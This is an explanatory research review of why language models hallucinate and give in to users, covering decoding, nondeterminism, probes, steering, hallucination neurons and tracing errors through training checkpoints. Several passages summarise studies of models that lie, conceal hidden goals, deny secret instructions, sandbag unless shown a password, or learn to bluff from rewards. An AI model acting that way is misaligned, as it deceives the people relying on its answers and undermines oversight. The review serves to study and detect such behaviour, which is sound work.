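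Diffusion language models offer another way to test left-to-right generation. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared one such model, Dream-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training. Dream answered 6% of a set of precise factual questions correctly and Qwen 9%. When asked about things that don't exist, Dream answered as if they did 98.5% of the time and Qwen 94%. A second pair, LLaDA-8B and Llama 3 8B, showed larger gaps in the same direction, but those models didn't share training data or weights.

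So models can hallucinate without generating text from left to right. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of committing to earlier words, because these diffusion models can't change a word once they have filled it in, and an early mistake stays in place as it does in an ordinary model. Dream's extra training also changed its weights and may have erased some of its knowledge.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the last problem by running one image-describing model, Dimple, in both orders. With its usual diffusion order, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned weren't in the picture, compared with 16.2% when it wrote roughly from left to right. The left-to-right order also reduced its language errors from 13.8% to 2.0%, so the diffusion order may have worked worse in general.

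### Temperature

The decoding rule is easier to change than the architecture because it requires no training. At each step the network gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using a temperature T:

pᵢ = e^{zᵢ/T} / Σⱼ e^{zⱼ/T}

Lowering the temperature T shifts probability from other tokens to the most likely one, and raising it does the reverse. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called deterministic or greedy decoding.

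Suppose a model is asked when a museum opened and, at T = 1, gives 1911 a probability of 60% and 1912 a probability of 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 2.25 to 1, which gives 1911 a probability of 69%. The last column of the table assumes many such questions and a calibrated model, so the more probable answer is right 60% of the time.

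| Temperature | Runs that answer 1911 | Chance that two runs disagree | Right answers across many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% | 51% |

Greedy decoding does best here, but it is wrong 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answers in every run. This removes the disagreement between runs that would have revealed the model's uncertainty.

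Temperature has even less effect when the model is confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's error rate on their questions was 83% at temperature 0, 83% at 0.6 and 82% at 0.9.

Greedy decoding doesn't always give the most probable answer either, because it chooses one token at a time. If a model gives "Mary Jones" a probability of 45%, "John Smith" 30% and "John Brown" 25%, greedy decoding picks "John" first, because the two Johns total 55%, and then "Smith". Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them later, can avoid this. Zhang and colleagues thought it might also reduce snowballing, but they couldn't try it through OpenAI's interface.

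### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding can produce different text for the same request to the same model, although in theory it should produce the same text every time. Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference of this kind can change which one ranks first.

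A language model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. The paper also shows that a common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

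The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so different text doesn't always mean inconsistent answers.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later alternative, LLM-42, which checks and redoes parts of the output only for requests that need exact repeatability.

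Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws, doesn't solve this because the seed controls the sampling but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Rounding also shifts the probabilities from which a model samples at higher temperatures (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

These differences can be large enough to distort a comparison between models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. On the larger MATH-500 it was about one point. Long chains of thought make the problem worse, because one changed word early in the chain can change the rest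 of the reasoning.

Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on MATH-500. Yuan and colleagues recommend it for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Otherwise, they advise averaging several sampled runs and reporting the spread.

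## What the network's internal states show

Greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty from the user, but in an open model researchers can still read the activations that produced the answer. They want to know whether a model that states a falsehood also represents the truth internally, in which case a lack of knowledge can't explain the falsehood.

### Probes, features and interventions

The activations at one layer for one token form a list of numbers h, usually thousands of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

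p = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong, and then test the probe on new ones. The network doesn't change. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with some property of the text, such as mentioning a city. It often takes the form of a direction d, which means that the activations move along d when the property is present. In an activation intervention, researchers change the activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the output. The most common kind, steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction:

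h′ = h + αd

A probe can show only that the activations contain some information. An intervention can show that a feature affects what the model writes.

### Reading correctness from activations

In an early experiment described in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a model true and false statements one at a time and trained a small network to classify them as true or false using the model's activations. The network succeeded, and later researchers found that a linear probe is enough. But the model was only reading the statements, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model writes a falsehood of its own.

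In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested answers that models had written themselves, using two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The signal was strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives the AUROC of four ways to detect errors in the instruction-tuned models. The first uses the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer itself.

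| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer does best everywhere, though its lead over the token scores is small for Llama. Much of what it detects is apparently already in the output probabilities. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the token scores, except between similar tasks such as two sets of factual questions. This poor transfer is evidence against a single internal signal for truth.

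Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer every question 30 times and let the probe choose among the answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions that the model mostly got wrong. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one. The largest gains are less impressive than they look, because the groups were defined by the model's failures. If a model gives the same wrong answer in more than half of its attempts, picking the most common answer always fails, so any other method can only do as well or better. The overall gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem.

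Some errors are much harder to recognise from the activations than others. A probe could identify questions that drew many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but was much worse at identifying those to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This fits the claim in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A model probably recalls a firmly learned misconception much as it recalls a fact, which would leave little difference for a probe to detect.

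### Hidden knowledge or better calibration

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations gets 75%. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on the paper of the same name, Casper (2023) argued against concluding from this gap that the model knows the truth about the other 5% and hides it.

For that paper, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with direct questions on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The GPT-J results below include a weighted average of the probabilities from the two methods.

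| Test | Asked directly | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the model were hiding the truth, the probe would often be confidently right when the model's direct answer was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where one of the two usually had low confidence when they disagreed. They were more common on CREAK, but the direct answers on that dataset were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each test and suspect that a better one would have changed the CREAK results substantially.

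The probes were also better calibrated, probably because they had been trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model then scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. So a good part of the probe's advantage came from its training, not from access to information that the model's answers left out.

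The same objection applies to Orgad and colleagues, whose probes learned from labelled answers to the same kinds of questions as the test questions, while the methods they beat did not. A probe can learn which questions in a dataset a model tends to get wrong, which would also explain why the probes transferred poorly. But this can't fully explain how a probe picked better answers from 30 attempts at the same question, because that required the activations to differ between right and wrong answers.

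Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The network may compute something that has no effect on its answer, and only an intervention can rule this out.

### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used interventions to study what determines whether a model answers a question. They asked Gemma 2, Google's open model, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

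To find features, they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Most of the strengths aᵢ are zero for any given token. For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" or the film "20 Angry Men". Both showed this pattern across all four categories.

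The chat version normally declines to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When Ferrando and colleagues added the known-name direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, the model made up an answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

The evidence is stronger for refusals than for invented answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction to the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

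The added vector was about twice as large as the network's activations, so steering could have disrupted the network in other ways. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same strength. A plausible mechanism involves attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some of these heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names.

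*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. According to the technology site Sify, Claude said it had no definitive record of Michael Batkin, a made-up sports figure. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered because the familiar-name features suppressed the features that lead it to decline.

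This suggests that a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't retained the particular fact. For example, Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, so a chatbot might recognise it without having stored the title of his dissertation. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened in his case.

The mechanism may also explain why Kang and colleagues could teach a model to abstain only when their "I don't know" examples matched the gaps in its knowledge. A model that already has a feature for unfamiliar names only needs to learn to connect it with declining to answer. If the "I don't know" examples are assigned at random, no such feature predicts which questions will have that answer.

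### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 on which it always gave wrong answers without declining. For each neuron j, they measured its share of its layer's output,

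‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the layer's output and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j. They then fitted a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which are more active when the model is giving a wrong answer, are the H-neurons.

There were very few of them. The table shows four of the six models and gives, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

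| Model | H-neurons per million | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78% (62%) | 91% (81%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 84% (65%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70% (56%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 83% (68%) | 97% (70%) |

So a tiny set of neurons predicts errors fairly well, although for Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than random neurons on invented things.

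Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, give in when challenged and comply with harmful requests. For each unit increase in the factor, the rate of compliance rose by about 3 points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, a modest effect over the whole range. The increase wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy first rose and then fell, perhaps because strong amplification pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

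Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If they are right, hallucination and sycophancy share part of their cause. But one of the four tests counts following the text in the prompt as compliance, and the user may have wanted the model to do that, as with the falsehoods planted by Sadi and colleagues.

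In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version. Their classifiers again predicted errors, with AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. But the researchers counted refusals as errors, so the classifiers may partly detect refusals.

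Cavus and colleagues' interventions are harder to reconcile with the name "hallucination neurons", which suggests that switching the neurons off should make a model more accurate. Doing so lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the activity of the hallucination neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues take the drop to 47.2% as confirmation of a causal effect, since it was statistically significant and larger than the drop for random neurons. But the difference between the two drops is only one percentage point. They didn't test compliance, so Gao and colleagues' main claim about behaviour still needs an independent check.

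The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. When several neurons carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Of the 22 H-neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out. Resampling the training examples changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Cavus and colleagues therefore accept that a few neurons are enough to predict errors, but they do not accept that hallucination is located in those neurons.

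### Which stage built the mechanism

Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the finished assistants to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance in all six base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. The H-neurons' weights also changed less than those of most other neurons between the base model and the assistant. These results are good evidence that the signal already exists after pretraining.

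Neurons that respond to unfamiliar questions should predict errors both before and after later training, whatever that training did with their output, so finding that they do doesn't show that pretraining built the behaviour. Gao and colleagues go further and attribute the neurons to the pretraining objective. That is possible, but they didn't vary the objective, and the training text could be responsible instead.

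The known-name features show how two stages of training can contribute to a behavior. Pretraining produced the features, since the sparse autoencoders that revealed them were trained on the base model. Google later taught the chat model to decline to answer, and the same features control that behavior. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The places where the network stores facts and the direction that separates true from false statements largely stayed the same, while the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. Confidence also changed, but the "entropy neurons" thought to regulate it were largely the same in both versions, so they don't explain the change. Post-training therefore seems to change how a model acts on its knowledge more than where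 it stores it. Comparing models only before and after post-training can't show which training step or examples caused a change.

### Separating lies from ignorance

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers false while leaving its representation of the truth in place. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic task where some models had learned to bluff from the rewards. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to detect whether a statement follows from the given facts. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had learned to claim that almost everything follows.

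The probe still ranked statements that follow above those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so ignorance doesn't explain the false answers. The researchers didn't refit the probe, so it can't have picked up a new pattern that appeared during training. But the scores of the statements that don't follow had shifted towards "follows", and with its original cutoff the probe misjudged 55% to 98% of them. A developer who used it as a lie detector would have missed most of the bluffs. The test covers one small model on one artificial task, and it doesn't show whether the distinction still influences what the model writes.

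A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be unsure rather than dishonest. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) measured how readily four models changed their answers about 12 health claims when shown conflicting evidence. None moved much towards clearly false claims. In each of the two open models, how readily the model changed its answers was associated with an internal measure of uncertainty, but the measure differed between the two. With only 12 claims, this is weak evidence that uncertainty contributes to sycophancy.

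*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared methods on Claude models that lie in five situations. One situation used prompts from MASK. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. The other three used models trained to deny a secret instruction, to conceal a hidden goal, or to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

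To rule out ignorance, the researchers checked that the models had the right information, for example by removing the pressure to lie. This check is more reliable in some situations than in others. They kept only the harmful questions that Claude answered correctly in a neutral setting and wrongly in the harmful one. A model that guessed independently each time on a two-option question would pass this filter a quarter of the time, so some of these "lies" may be guesses. The password-locked model might also believe its wrong solutions. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it pointed out an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of right ones.

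The methods had to work without labelled examples from the situations being tested, since in practice nobody may know when a model is lying. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Neither method supplied the missing answers, so the improvement is further evidence that the models already had many of them.

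Wang and colleagues found that truth probes and steering towards honesty did worse than these simpler methods. Asking the model whether its own statement was true detected lies fairly well (average AUROC 0.82), and asking a version fine-tuned for honesty raised this to 0.88. The result for probes isn't surprising, because they were trained on generic true and false statements, and Orgad and colleagues had found that probes transfer poorly between tasks.

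## How to trace a failure to its cause

When a finished assistant gives false answers, the quickest way to narrow down which part of its training to change is to ask earlier versions of the same model the same questions. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after the final stage, RLVR. It has also published most of the training data. The main exception is the pretraining text of Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

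### Sycophancy at successive stages

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of sycophancy on these checkpoints. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer about mathematics or medicine to a wrong one after the user objects. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with a view the user has stated, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise.

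| Test | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the final sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause. Results were similar for a third model, SmolLM3.

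In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of DPO on the same OLMo 3 model. When they challenged its correct answers to multiple-choice questions, the model gave up 12% of them after SFT and 32% after DPO. The two papers used different questions, objections and answer formats, any of which could explain the gap.

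Blank and colleagues also retrained the DPO stage, which gives better evidence than comparing checkpoints. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in to users far less often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%.

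In Tülu 3, the official DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy on this test. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models write new answers to the same prompts, DPO more than doubled it. The effect of DPO on sycophancy therefore depends on the data, and comparing checkpoints measures only the effect of one recipe.

### Firmness and influence

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement about where sycophancy starts. An answer changes only if the user's claim has more influence than the model's initial preference for its own answer. They measure both in log-odds:

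lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its initial lead. Suppose a claim pushes a base model with a lead of 1 by 1.5, and an assistant with a lead of 4 by 3. The base model changes its answer and the assistant doesn't, although the claim influenced the assistant twice as much. In the models tested, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so counting changed answers can make an assistant look more independent than it is.

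Yao and colleagues compared answers that models held equally firmly. They found that base models already deferred to a claim placed in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected to an earlier answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models and found that most gave way to objections even before post-training. They used moral judgements and wrote the model's first answer themselves, so a model could be abandoning an answer it would not have chosen itself. To allow for this, they measured how much more often the model changed its answer after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose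 from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. A failure in a base model therefore does not necessarily come from ordinary web text.

Models with similar average scores can also fail on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the final Tülu 3 8B model would give way on under pressure. Its answers without pressure predicted some of this. Adding data from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding data from another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. An investigator should therefore trace a particular false answer through the model's own checkpoints rather than those of a related model.

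### Accuracy and abstention at successive stages

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared the Tülu 3 checkpoints with the Llama 3.1 base model on 20 datasets. Accuracy and appropriate abstention mostly improved through SFT and DPO. On questions that leave out a necessary detail, however, abstention dropped sharply at SFT, perhaps because the training examples contained few such questions. An average over all the datasets would have hidden this drop. The later RLVR stage made abstention worse.

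Post-training can also help a model use what it already represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". Probes on every model's activations could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, but their post-trained versions answered much better. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that pretraining failed to teach the fact.

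### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration shows how to narrow a change down to one stage. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and another 100 given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points.

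The early evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, and from OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites both for the finding that RLHF can harm calibration by concentrating probability on too few answers. The GPT-4 histograms, which OpenAI reprinted in its paper on hallucination, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. With only two versions to compare, outsiders couldn't tell which part of the later training was responsible.

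*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the calibration of a Mistral 7B base model with that of versions after SFT and after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and SFT both use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and DPO doesn't. This fits the result, but one series of models can't establish it as a general rule.

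Poor calibration may mean only that the probabilities have become too extreme. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, and post-training squares the odds from 2.33 to 5.44, raising the probability to 84%. Doubling the temperature would restore the original 70%. If no temperature restores calibration, the training has done more than sharpen the distribution. Yao and colleagues found signs of sharpening in finished assistants, whose median probability for their chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy.

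### What else changes between checkpoints

A base model may continue a question with more questions, so testers usually show it some example answers first. If they then test the assistant without examples, they have changed both the weights and the prompt. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) avoids this by giving both models the same six worked examples, and also tests the assistant in its usual chat format. Comparing the two models on the shared prompt measures the effect of the weights, and comparing the assistant's results on the two prompts measures the effect of the format. For factual questions, some of the examples should say "I don't know", or the base model will learn from them to always answer.

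The format can also affect confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found assistants to be more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Discarding unusable responses is another problem, because the remaining answers may come from easier questions. Yang and colleagues scored base models on ELEPHANT using only coherent responses, and Yao and colleagues had to drop the OLMo 2 base model from their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

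Abstention can also lower a model's error rate without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After training, the assistant declines the 40 hardest, of which the base model got 5 right, and gives the same answers as before to the other 60. It gets 45 of those 60 right, so the error rate among attempted answers falls from 50% to 25%. Testers can avoid mistaking this for new knowledge by also comparing the models on the same questions when both are told to answer every one.

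### Testing one false answer

Suppose a chatbot has given a wrong title for someone's dissertation. The cheapest tests come first:

1. Repeat the exact question about 20 times in new conversations. If the right title has a 10% chance of appearing each time, there is still a 12% chance that it never will.
2. Reword the question in about ten ways, with several runs of each. Wording matters only if answers differ more between wordings than between repeats.
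3. Ask the question in isolation, without the user's opinion or the rest of the conversation. If the error followed an earlier mistake in the same response, prefix repair can test whether that mistake mattered.
4. Put the question to the base model and any checkpoints in between, with the same example answers each time. Use several wordings to see whether the base model reliably knew the title.
5. Search the training text for the true title and the false one, and note how many different forms each appears in. Influence functions can suggest relevant documents that don't contain the title.
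6. Retrain without the suspected data. For comparison, train another model after removing the same amount of unrelated data.
7. Change the reward and keep everything else the same, for example by giving "I don't know" more credit than a wrong answer.

The tables show what each cause predicts in a clear case. The first covers the tests that need no training data.

| Suspected cause | Repeated | Reworded | Asked in isolation | Base model |
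|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from pretraining | Answers vary | Answers vary | Still wrong | Answers vary |
| Falsehood copied from the text | Same falsehood | Same falsehood | Still wrong | Same falsehood |
| Fact stored but hard to retrieve | Often the same error | Right in some wordings | Still wrong in this wording | Right in some wordings |
| Fact displaced by fine-tuning | Often the same error | Mostly wrong | Still wrong | Right |
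| Guessing learned after pretraining | Answers vary | Answers vary | Still wrong | No clear favourite |
| Agreement with the user | User's answer | User's answer | Right | Right without the user's claim |
| Earlier mistake in the response | Wrong after the same mistake | Wrong after the same mistake | Right | Right in isolation |

The second covers the tests that need the training data or a new training run.

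| Suspected cause | Search of the training text | Retraining without suspected data | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from pretraining | Few or no mentions | No data to remove, but adding the fact helps | More abstention, no right answer |
| Falsehood copied from the text | Falsehood appears | Falsehood becomes rarer | Falsehood may remain |
| Fact stored but hard to retrieve | True fact in few forms | No data to remove, but adding new wordings helps | Perhaps more abstention |
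| Fact displaced by fine-tuning | New facts about similar subjects | Right answer returns | Perhaps more abstention |
| Guessing learned after pretraining | Confident answers to unfamiliar questions | More abstention, if the examples taught it | More abstention, if the reward taught it |
| Agreement with the user | Replies that endorse mistakes | Less agreement | Less agreement, if false agreement costs reward |
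| Earlier mistake in the response | No clear prediction | Little change | Fewer errors, if the reward checks each claim |

The first four tests can't distinguish a missing fact from a learned habit of guessing, because the resulting error usually requires both. Only the later tests can separate them.

The search can also miss a real cause. OLMo 3's preference data contained about 260,000 pairs, and Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model wrongly giving in. They then used activations to find the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, but removing those didn't reduce sycophancy. The effect was spread thinly over the whole dataset, and they detected it only by changing which model wrote the preferred answers.

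### When causes combine

Researchers often change one factor at a time, but the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the training. The error rates in this table are invented.

| | No reward for guessing | Reward for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown facts in fine-tuning | 20% | 25% |
| Unknown facts in fine-tuning | 30% | 50% |

Unknown facts add 10 points to the error rate without the reward and 25 points with it. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

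(50 − 25) − (30 − 20) = 15 points

A team that starts with neither factor and adds them separately will find effects of 10 and 5 points, which add up to only half of the 30-point rise. A team that starts with both and removes them separately will find effects of 25 and 20 points, which add up to more than the whole rise. Both teams measured correctly, but neither used a factorial design, which tests all four combinations.

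Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. If each factor multiplied the odds of an error by a fixed amount, the two together would produce an error rate of about 36%. The rate in this invented example is 50%, well above that, so these factors interact on either scale.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with two settings each give 32. A practical compromise is to use less demanding tests to pick the two or three most likely causes, then run every combination of those.

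### Controls, seeds and sample size

A control group should go through everything except the suspected cause. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied false statements that models write while reasoning towards a right answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole response, including those statements. After training, recall of the false statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. Recall of similar statements about questions left out of training rose by 0.17 points. Without this second group, the rise could have been explained by models becoming more confident in general. Atmakuru and Goyal measured recall with multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show how often a model would state the falsehoods without being asked about them.

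Experiments on rewards need a similar precaution. *CALIBER* (2026) compares ways of training models to state their confidence. It first trains every model to use the required format, because otherwise a model could score better just by having learned where to write the number.

Detecting a 5-point difference takes more questions than many tests have. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each model is roughly

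n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090 if each model gets different questions. Asking both models the same questions requires fewer. About 470 are enough if 10% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Testing models on more questions doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. Suppose runs of the same recipe that differ only in their random seed have error rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 5-point gap between two recipes could easily be luck. With five runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.3 points. Researchers should therefore count training runs, not just questions,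 when judging how strong their evidence is.

The test should also include topics that the remedy didn't cover. In a second experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI writing, all news texts, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chat messages it tended to mistake one for the other, which a test on news alone would have missed.

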